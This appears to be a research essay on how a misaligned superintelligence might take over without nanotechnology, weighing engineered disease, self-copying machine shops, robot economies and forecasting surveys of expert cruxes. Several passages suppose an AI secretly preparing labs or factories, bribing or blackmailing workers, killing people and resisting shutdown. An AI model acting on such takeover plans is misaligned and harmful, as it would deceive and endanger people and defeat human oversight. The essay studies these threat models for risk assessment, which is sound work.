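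The results also give a more general reason for caution about extrapolating from tests of knowledge. Chatbots had already beaten experts on written biology tests, and specialists and skilled forecasters in a companion survey expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only 5 per cent did. Predicting that a superintelligence would find laboratory work easy because it would know so much biology may be a similar mistake on a larger scale. Trials in which AI directs trained staff or an automated laboratory on a harmless problem would be better evidence, particularly if they recorded how many experiments failed before the AI succeeded.

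An AI that used disease would also need abilities outside biology that present systems seem to lack. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down.

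### Secrecy, speed and factories

Disease comes closest to replacing nanotechnology in the early stages of an attack. A laboratory is much easier to hide than a robot factory or a mine, so people might get no warning while the AI prepared. They would get some warning once the attack began, because they would fall ill at different times and in different places, rather than all dying at once as in "AGI Ruin". Even in a very fast pandemic, some governments would probably keep working for days or weeks, and they might use that time to look for the cause.

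The larger difference is that a disease can't run factories afterwards and would kill the people who do. Engineered organisms that could run them would be far harder to design than a germ, and would raise again most of the doubts that led people to drop nanotechnology. Without such organisms, the AI would have to spare some human workers or already have machines that could do their jobs.

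## Whether AI systems could sustain themselves without people

No AI system today could keep running for long without human workers. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes forecasting when one could, rather than when people will build "artificial general intelligence", a term so loose that people disagree about whether it already exists. A population of AI systems would meet her standard if, with the machinery it already had, it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. An AI intelligent enough to run a power station through robots wouldn't count unless it actually had the robots.

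Cotra thinks a population of AI systems that could sustain itself without people might exist by about 2031, and more likely than not will exist by 2036. If nanofactories worked, they might make an AI self-sufficient within days.

### What a data centre depends on

A data centre needs a constant supply of electricity. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) allows about 12 kilowatts for a server with eight AI chips, so 10,000 such servers need 120 megawatts. Almost all of that power turns into heat, so the pumps and fans that remove the heat must also run constantly. A gas-fired power station needs fuel, pipelines and maintenance crews. Solar panels need no fuel, but supplying power at night requires batteries, which wear out.

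The other equipment wears out too. Binder estimates that each server's hardware costs about $275,000, and its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking costs another $150,000. More than a third of the total is therefore for things other than computers, and these come from many different factories.

New chips are harder to get than pumps or batteries. Someone has to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and print circuits on them with lithography machines. Ships, lorries and cables connect these steps, and people work at every stage. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where, even if robots do 99 per cent of the work, somebody has to be there to do the rest.

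Lee also imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip factories would be profitable, and that a very able AI could do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first point applies only if the companies finish before the people disappear, and her second requires the AI to keep its existing computers running while it learns.

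Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now work to keep the world's AI systems running. She would like someone to map the whole chain of work, task by task, and track how the number of workers changes.

Automation can advance very far without bringing that number to zero. In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses farming as an example. Tractors and harvesters have raised yields enormously, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and output would fall to zero. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely carry on alone, "parity" for the point at which losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people, and "supremacy" for the point at which output would rise if the people left. To survive without people, an AI needs only adequacy, but in every industry that its computers depend on.

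Forecasts of rapid growth can mislead people about takeover, because an economy can grow quickly while still depending on human workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a few tasks that only people can do wouldn't hold the economy back much. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. That is a reasonable reply to economists such as Jones and Tonetti, in whose model every task is essential and the "weak links" limit total output. But an economy 20 times as large as today's would still stop if the people doing the twentieth task died.

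### Counting doublings

Any replacement for human industry has to grow, at a rate set by its doubling time. A million-fold increase takes about 20 doublings, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

| What copies itself | Time to double | Time to grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Robot economy using present methods | About 1 year | 20 years |
| Robot economy with methods chosen to suit robots | 4 to 8 months | 7 to 13 years |
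| Carl Feynman's small machine shop | 5 weeks | 100 weeks |
| Animal tissue that grows as fast as fruit flies | 1 to 3 days | 20 to 60 days |
| Drexler's nanofactory | 2.8 hours | 2.3 days |

A robot economy wouldn't need all 20 doublings, because it could begin with existing industry. Ten thousand robots would become more than 100 million after 14 doublings, while a one-kilogram nanofactory would weigh only about 1,000 tonnes after 20.

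### Robots built in existing factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical industry to speed up in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

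That order would support Christiano's view that nanotechnology will come too late to matter much. But Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might never need a large robot industry, because they could direct people and robots in biological laboratories until they had small self-copying machines. Lee agrees that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades.

Binder also arrives at about a year, using tables in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. He adds figures for each industry's buildings and machinery, and how fast they wear out. John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it used all its output to make more of itself. Binder starts with free labour and then adds costs and delays one at a time. These are his results for factories that run around the clock, with pauses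 for maintenance:

| Assumption added | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months |
| Robots cost $30,000 each, and computing has a price too | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings take six | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

Consumption makes by far the largest difference, and an AI with no people to supply could avoid it. The price of robots and computing matters less, though a tenfold increase in both would raise the second figure from 11 months to 18.

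The first doubling would be slower because today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but little machinery. In the second part of his series, Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double, then about two more years to double again. He uses energy as his main measure because making anything requires it. The number of robots would pass 20 million in about the fourth year.

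Growth could later become faster than one doubling a year. In Binder's third part, industry drops the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that exist only because people work there. It also uses cheaper, less durable equipment, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a waste in an economy that doubles every year. Some old methods become attractive again because labour is nearly free. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed less machinery than a modern one but many more workers. Together these changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

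All these figures assume that AI can already do every job in the factories. The government's tables show how much machinery a chip factory needs, but not whether an AI would know how to run it. An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder there commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

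Today's robots are a long way from doing every job. According to Cotra, companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful yet. She thinks their main weakness is their software, and Binder agrees that hardware isn't the obstacle. He points out that amputees have farmed and welded using artificial hands with just two rigid fingers. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

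That calculation fails if the robot breaks first. Lee describes a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, so it has to go back to the factory. He is also cautious because of the delivery robots he saw at George Mason University. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but six years later they hadn't, though he knows of no technical breakthrough they still needed. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

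Low profits may be part of the reason the delivery robots spread slowly, and profit might not matter to an AI preparing to do without people. Repairs would still matter, because robots that broke down every week would spend much of their time fixing one another.

### Machine tools that copy themselves

Carl Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, proposes starting with something much smaller than an economy. His "Autofac" is a metal shed about a metre across that weighs 50 kilograms and contains a small robot and a set of machine tools. An AI in a distant data centre controls it. Someone supplies steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac builds a copy of itself in about five weeks.

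He gets the five weeks from an estimate, confirmed by a professional machinist, that one person would need about a year to build a complete machine shop. Feynman's tools are a fifth of the usual size, so at the same cutting speed they travel a fifth as far and each job takes a fifth of the time. The Autofac runs around the clock, which makes it four times as fast, but it is clumsier than a person, so he doubles the time. A year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

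The estimate is very sensitive to the first number. A commenter under *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* guessed that copying everything a machine shop can make would take about five years instead of one. The Autofac would then double every six months and take ten years instead of two to grow a million-fold.

Feynman gets a shorter doubling time than Binder mainly because he assumes smaller machines. He wrote in a comment on Binder's series that he too had started with a doubling time of about a year, and that he gained most by making everything smaller. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) also expected that the time a replicator of a given design takes to copy itself would be proportional to its length. This is also why people expect nanomachines to be so fast. But the rule can't hold at the smallest sizes. It implies that an Autofac a thousandth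 of a millimetre long would copy itself in three seconds, whereas even fast bacteria of about that size need 20 minutes.

An Autofac isn't self-sufficient, and Feynman doesn't claim that it is. By weight, its inputs are about 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else. He imagines putting one on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where its descendants would number about 1,000 after a year and start building windmills and a steel mill. Two years later there would be a billion. But each would need a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, containing the electronics and other parts that an Autofac can't make. A billion starter packs would weigh a million tonnes. Human industry would therefore still have to supply the chips, which are the hardest things for an AI to replace.

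Manufacturers have found it hard to remove the last few workers. Freitas and Merkle describe a factory that the Japanese company Fanuc opened in 1981, where robots built other robots. It ran unattended for one or two shifts out of three, but Fanuc still planned to employ 100 supervisors, and 200 once production had grown about fourfold. A commenter on Feynman's post had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining completely. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but the company still needed people. Feynman thinks the missing piece was an AI that could notice when something went wrong and change its plan. That may be right, but nobody has yet shown an AI keeping a whole machine shop running for months.

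Waiting for buildings and power would slow things further, and the faster the machines are, the more a wait costs. Binder works out the effect for a simple economy in which new equipment comes into use only after a delay. If the economy would grow at rate a with no delay, its actual rate g is

g = a × e^(−gL)

where L is the length of the delay and e is about 2.718. Suppose Autofacs can double in five weeks, but each new one waits six months for electricity. The doubling time rises to about 16 weeks. If engineers then made the machines copy themselves twice as fast, it would fall only to about 12 weeks. Binder lists some delays that extra labour can't remove, such as the time concrete takes to set, and the months of adjustment before a new chip factory produces mostly good chips.

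Even with delays, most of the growth happens late, so there is little to see at first. If the number of Autofacs doubled every five weeks, there would be about 1,000 after 50 weeks, weighing 50 tonnes in total and fitting in a warehouse. Fifty weeks later there would be a million. *If Drexler Is Wrong* suggests that an AI could have the first batch made secretly or in an ordinary factory. Starting with 1,000 would let it skip the first 50 weeks. A robot economy that doubled once a year would take ten years to grow from 1,000 machines to a million, giving people far longer to notice.

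### Living machines

Biology offers much shorter doubling times without Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. A population of fruit flies can double its total weight every one to three days, and metamorphosis gives a maggot a completely different body. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that engineered creatures could multiply as quickly as flies and then merge into large "biorobots", which would build ordinary mines and factories. The biorobots wouldn't need much of a brain, because AI systems would control them from outside.

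Real animals can grow rapidly from simple food, but that doesn't show that biology could provide everything else an AI would need to sustain itself without people. In the discussion of *If Drexler Is Wrong*, a critic objected that no fly has ever merged with millions of others into one working body, and that merging might produce too much waste heat. Another commenter, who considered synthetic biology a serious danger, saw no obvious way for it to make AI chips.

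How fast the flies reproduce would also matter less than it seems. If they multiplied a million-fold in 20 to 60 days and then started on a chip factory, the factory would still need lithography machines, clean rooms and months of adjustment. Fast growth would solve the shortage of workers, which is a large part of the problem, but the AI might still wait years for its first chips. Only a technology that also made computers, as Drexler's nanofactory is supposed to, would avoid that wait.

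### Ways round the problem

An AI without such a technology could keep people as workers. Cotra thinks AI systems might control the world securely while depending on people for important physical tasks. Such a takeover wouldn't require an unusual number of robot factories beforehand, so any warning would have to come from politics or from the AI's own behaviour. But people could still resist after the takeover by refusing to work.

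The more human workers an AI needed, the harder it would be for the AI to control them. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces through which it tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee guesses the number is closer to tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered all over the world. An AI might bribe or threaten a few thousand people in secret, but it would need something like a government to control tens of millions.

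An AI could also wait while people built the robot economy for their own reasons, as happens in *AI 2027*. By Binder's figures, people would then have at least several years of warning, since the factories would be visible. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate themselves as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

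An AI that killed people first and lived off what they left behind, as Byrnes imagines, would need the least preparation. Its supply of working chips would shrink every year. If a fifth of them failed each year (an invented figure), a million chips would fall to about 100,000 after ten years. The AI could compensate by making its software more efficient, so that each chip could run more copies, but Cotra expects these gains to run out eventually.

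It would also inherit buildings and machinery. Binder calculates that tearing these down for parts would speed up the growth of a robot economy by a few months at most. One reason is that people need most of them, though this wouldn't apply if the AI had killed everyone. The other is that much of what remains is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

Such an attack might come without warning, but the AI's survival would depend on how quickly it could restart chip production. If restarting took decades, as Lee fears it would for people who had only the textbooks, the AI's existing chips would probably fail first. Restarting might take only a few years if companies had already trained AI to run the factories.

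## What surveys and forecasting studies show about such cruxes

Nobody seems to have published a study of how much people's belief in AI takeover would change if they ruled out nanotechnology. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has done the closest work, asking people how the answers to dozens of other questions would change their estimates of AI risk. A few of those questions concern the physical means an AI might use, and FRI's scoring method would also work for a question about nanotechnology.

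### Scoring a crux

FRI asks a forecaster for the probability of a catastrophe, the probability that some other question will turn out "yes", and the probability of the catastrophe if it does. The probability of the catastrophe after a "no" follows from these by arithmetic. The question's "value of information" is how much the forecaster expects its answer to tell them about the catastrophe:

VOI = c × K(y, p) + (1 − c) × K(n, p)

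Here p is the forecaster's present probability of catastrophe, c is the chance of a "yes", and y and n are the probabilities of catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no". K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability is from an old one:

K(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If the answer wouldn't change the forecaster's estimate, K is zero. FRI then divides the result by the maximum possible score, which is the score for learning whether the catastrophe happens. In one of FRI's examples, a forecaster puts the risk at 20 per cent and sees a 35 per cent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. The risk estimate would rise to 28 per cent if that happened and fall to 15.7 per cent if it didn't. The question scores about 2 per cent of the maximum.

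A second measure, the "value of discrimination", is how far an answer would narrow the disagreement between two people. If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is D = K(a, b) + K(b, a), and

VOD = D now − [m × D after a "yes" + (1 − m) × D after a "no"]

where m is a compromise between their two estimates of the chance of a "yes" (the geometric mean of their odds). A negative score means that they should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

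In the invented example with three independent routes, learning whether the nanotechnology route works would score 17 per cent of the maximum on whether a takeover happens at all, and 73 per cent on whether one happens without warning. Both scores apply only if a misaligned superintelligence is already trying to take over. If there were only a one-in-four chance of such an attempt this century, and no other way for a takeover to happen, the scores would drop to 0.7 per cent and 22 per cent. Most of the uncertainty would then be about whether anyone builds a superintelligence and what its goals are. A study that covers only the total risk by 2100 could therefore give nanotechnology a very low score even if it matters a lot to how a takeover would happen.

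### What divides worried people from sceptics

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked that kind of question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. They came from an earlier FRI tournament, which had 169 participants according to Hadshar. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other well-informed people, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

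The participants read background material, argued online and had regular video calls with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent and the worried group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Several people attributed their change to the news rather than the discussions.

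Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI that ruled over billions of people forever wouldn't count. One worried participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely.

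The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into 37 questions, all but one of which will have an answer by 2030. None of the 37 mentions nanotechnology. The table shows five of the questions, with each group's median estimate of the risk after a "yes" and after a "no". The scores are percentages of the maximum value of information.

| By 2030... | Worried group: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: risk if yes / no | Score: worried / sceptics |
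|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 2.43 / 0 |
| Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% | 0.43 / 1.15 |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% | 1.35 / 0.90 |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0 / 0.45 |
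| A robot can assemble a complicated model car from instructions | 25% / 20% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 0.46 / 0 |

In both groups, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people the participants already trusted would change their minds. Participants probably saw a change of mind by someone with good judgement as a sign of new evidence, rather than as something to copy.

The question about lethal technology is the closest to the dispute about nanomachines. It had the second-highest median value of information for the sceptics, many of whom had argued that killing everyone is very difficult. Its median value for the worried group was zero. This is consistent with worried people regarding particular weapons only as illustrations, but it isn't strong evidence that they do. An engineered germ would count as much as a nanomachine, and the answer depends on the opinion of superforecasters, whom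 the worried group trusted less than alignment researchers. Participants also spent no more than ten minutes on the question.

Some sceptics had argued that AI couldn't cause extinction without great advances in robotics, which they didn't expect by 2100. A worried participant answered that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into doing its physical work. Yet the question of whether a robot could build a model car by 2030 noticeably moved the worried group's median estimate, while the median sceptic would learn practically nothing from the answer. One sceptic thought there was a 75 per cent chance that a robot would manage it, and would put the risk at 1.1 per cent either way. That is reasonable, because a robot that can build a model car is still a long way from running a chip factory.

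None of the questions would bring the groups much closer. The best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. In one typical pair, a worried participant put the risk at 22.9 per cent and a sceptic put it at 0.2 per cent. The worried participant would go up to 30.5 per cent if testers found these abilities and down to 19.4 per cent if they didn't, while the sceptic would barely move in either case. The gap would therefore grow after a "yes" and shrink after a "no". Since both thought a "no" more likely, they could expect the gap to fall from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, a reduction of only about 5 per cent.

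The sceptics' doubts were not mainly about whether AI could kill the last survivors. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median sceptic gave a 1 per cent chance and the median worried participant 32 per cent. The sceptics thought this ten times as likely as existential catastrophe, but the groups were still far apart.

The worried group and the sceptics disagreed much less when they considered longer periods and a wider range of harms. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable for most people within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics, though three of the 11 sceptics answered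 "never". Many sceptics therefore seem to accept that AI could eventually dominate the world, but not that it will soon. Beliefs about how quickly an AI could build its own industry might contribute to this disagreement, but so might the sceptics' expectation of slower progress in AI itself, which they mentioned more often.

### Asking experts to propose the questions

For the other FRI study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person which events would greatly change their estimate of the risk, and which later events would change it again, so the answers formed a branching tree. They wrote 75 questions based on the interviews, and eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would affect the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The study defined extinction as a world population below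 5,000.

The highest-scoring question, at 6.3 per cent of the maximum, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would fail to respond effectively. The second, at 3.6 per cent, was whether AI would take away important freedoms from many people by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for over a year. The fifth, at 1.4 per cent, was about whether germs that could cause extinction are feasible. It was the only one of the top five that concerned a particular weapon.

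These are low scores, but popular questions about AI on forecasting websites did worse. The best of the ten that McCaslin and colleagues examined scored 0.28 per cent. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Asking experts what would change their minds is therefore a better way to find cruxes than looking at popular forecasting questions. If nanotechnology were an important crux for many experts, interviews like these should reveal it. However, the experts were explaining why they expected extinction by 2100, not why they expected a takeover without warning.

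The high score for the question about germs is also relevant to the view that conventional means would be enough. The eight superforecasters apparently cared whether one particular weapon was possible, as the sceptics in the other study cared about lethal technology. But the superforecasters were already sceptical about AI risk, so their answers don't show how much worried experts' concern depends on biotechnology.

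The later work builds on these two studies. *Conditional Trees* (Metaculus, 2024), a series on a public forecasting website, lets anyone forecast ten of the questions and will run until 2100. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) appears to be the journal version of the experiment with 22 people, so it probably adds no new participants.

### Surveys that divide the risk by cause

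Older surveys did ask about nanotechnology. In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave an informal questionnaire, the *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, to people at a conference on the subject. The median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5 per cent from molecular nanotechnology weapons, 5 per cent from superintelligent AI, 2 per cent from an engineered pandemic and 0.5 per cent from a nanotechnology accident.

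These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They show that some people who studied such risks once feared nanotechnology as much as AI, and feared nanotechnology weapons far more than accidents. But the survey listed nanotechnology and AI separately, so the results don't show how many respondents pictured an AI building the weapons, or whether they would have worried less about AI if they had learned that such weapons were impossible.

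In 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The results were published in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among several scenarios, including a takeover by a single superintelligence, a more gradual loss of human influence, war and deliberate misuse. They disagreed considerably, and most were very unsure of their answers.

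That survey is useful for the nanotechnology dispute because it separated sudden from gradual takeover and found support for both. The 75 specialists disagreed about which kind of catastrophe to expect, so they would probably also disagree about whether nanotechnology is a crux. But the scenarios differed in who lost control and how, not in which machines or weapons the AI used, so the survey can't show how many researchers would change their minds if nanomachines were impossible.

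Metaculus has also asked whether nanotechnology will be the main cause of a global catastrophe, if one kills at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. A forecaster's answer doesn't show whether nanotechnology is a crux for them. They could reasonably give a very low probability and still think that an AI would need nanotechnology to take over without warning, either because they consider such a takeover unlikely or because they would count the AI, rather than its nanomachines, as the main cause.

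### How far to trust the numbers

All of these studies were small, and none used a random sample of experts. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between their groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. People who agree to spend weeks discussing extinction may also be unusual in other ways. In both FRI studies, most of the worried participants were experts and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, so differences between them might come from their training rather than their views about AI.

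The estimates can also change a lot with more thought. After about ten minutes, the worried participants' median estimate of the risk was 37 per cent if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. After about an hour on the same question, the median was 17 per cent, lower than the group's original estimate of the total risk. Relying on a quick answer about nanofactories would be unwise, since most people have thought about them even less.

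People also don't always change their minds in the way they predict. Worried participants often said that new government policies would make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered theirs during the project because politicians and regulators had started to pay attention to AI.

Forecasters who predict elections or prices can learn from their mistakes because they soon find out what happened. They can't do this with extinction, because no one would be left to check the forecasts if it happened, and if it hasn't happened by 2100, a person who gave it a 20 per cent chance may still have been right. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can score forecasts for 2030, but a forecaster who does well on those might still be badly wrong about superintelligence. Estimates of how one belief depends on another are even harder to check, because the condition they assume may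 never occur.

A study of cruxes can show what people believe even if nobody ever learns which estimates were accurate. For example, it can show that someone's estimates are inconsistent, or that they would hardly change their mind about AI risk if nanomachines were impossible.

### A study that would ask directly

A better study would start by giving everyone the same situation, so that their doubts about whether anyone will build such an AI don't hide their views about nanotechnology:

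> A misaligned superintelligence begins trying to gain lasting control over the world. Robots, laboratories and chip factories are as common as they are today.

Participants would then estimate the chance of two conclusions:

> A. AI systems gain lasting control over the world, against human wishes, within 30 years.
>
> B. They do so within six months, before any government realises that an attempt is under way.

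After that they would read one more assumption, and estimate A and B again:

> Nobody, including this AI, can ever build a nanofactory, because molecules don't behave the way a nanofactory would require. The AI is just as intelligent as you assumed before, and it can still do anything that living cells can do.

The remark about intelligence is there because FRI's participants mostly treated each event as evidence about the rest of the world, which makes it hard to tell how much they thought the event itself mattered. The remark about living cells keeps participants from also ruling out engineered organisms. Some participants could read a different assumption, that nanofactories are possible but building the first one takes at least ten years of experiments. If the two assumptions affected B equally, the participants would be worried about how soon nanofactories could be built, rather than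 whether they are possible.

The order of the questions matters:

1. Estimate A and B before anyone has mentioned nanotechnology. Half of the participants answer B first.
2. List the routes you had in mind, including "something nobody has thought of".
3. Estimate the chance that the AI could build a nanofactory within a year.
4. Read the assumption about nanofactories, and estimate A and B again.
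5. Do the same without engineered disease, then without any rapid growth of robot industry, and finally without all three. The order of the first two varies.

Listing the routes early lets readers notice when someone adds a new one only after giving up nanotechnology as a route. Researchers can use the estimate from the third step to calculate the value of information.

People may also lower their estimates because the questioner seems to expect it. To check for this, half of each group could first read an irrelevant assumption, such as that people can never live permanently on Mars. If that reduced their estimates of takeover by five points, a similar fall after the assumption about nanofactories would be very weak evidence that their estimates depend on nanofactories.

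The participants should include AI safety researchers who expect a takeover, superforecasters who don't, chemists and molecular biologists, and engineers who work on robots or chips. The chemists' answers would deserve extra weight on the third step, but not on what an AI could do with a robot factory. If a group had 100 people, half of whom read about Mars first, and individual changes typically varied by about 20 points, researchers could be fairly confident that a difference of eight points or more was real. Recruiting 100 AI safety researchers would be hard, since Clarke and his colleagues got only 75 replies.

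The three positions predict different results:

| Position | Without nanofactories | Without disease or robot industry | Without all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology only illustrates what a superintelligence could do | A and B hardly change | A and B hardly change | A and B stay high, because the AI would find something else |
| Conventional means would be enough | A hardly changes | A falls if both are missing | A falls a long way |
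| Sudden, unopposed takeover depends on nanotechnology | A hardly changes, but B falls by half or more | B hardly changes | A and B both fall a long way |

Researchers should report both the medians and how many people fit each pattern. If half of a group abandoned B completely and the other half didn't change their minds, an average would suggest that the group's views depend moderately on nanotechnology, which isn't true of anyone in it.

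Someone could also fit one pattern for A and another for B. A large fall in A after the first assumption would be harder to explain under any of the three positions. It would mean that many people's belief in takeover had depended on nanotechnology, perhaps including some who had called it only an example.
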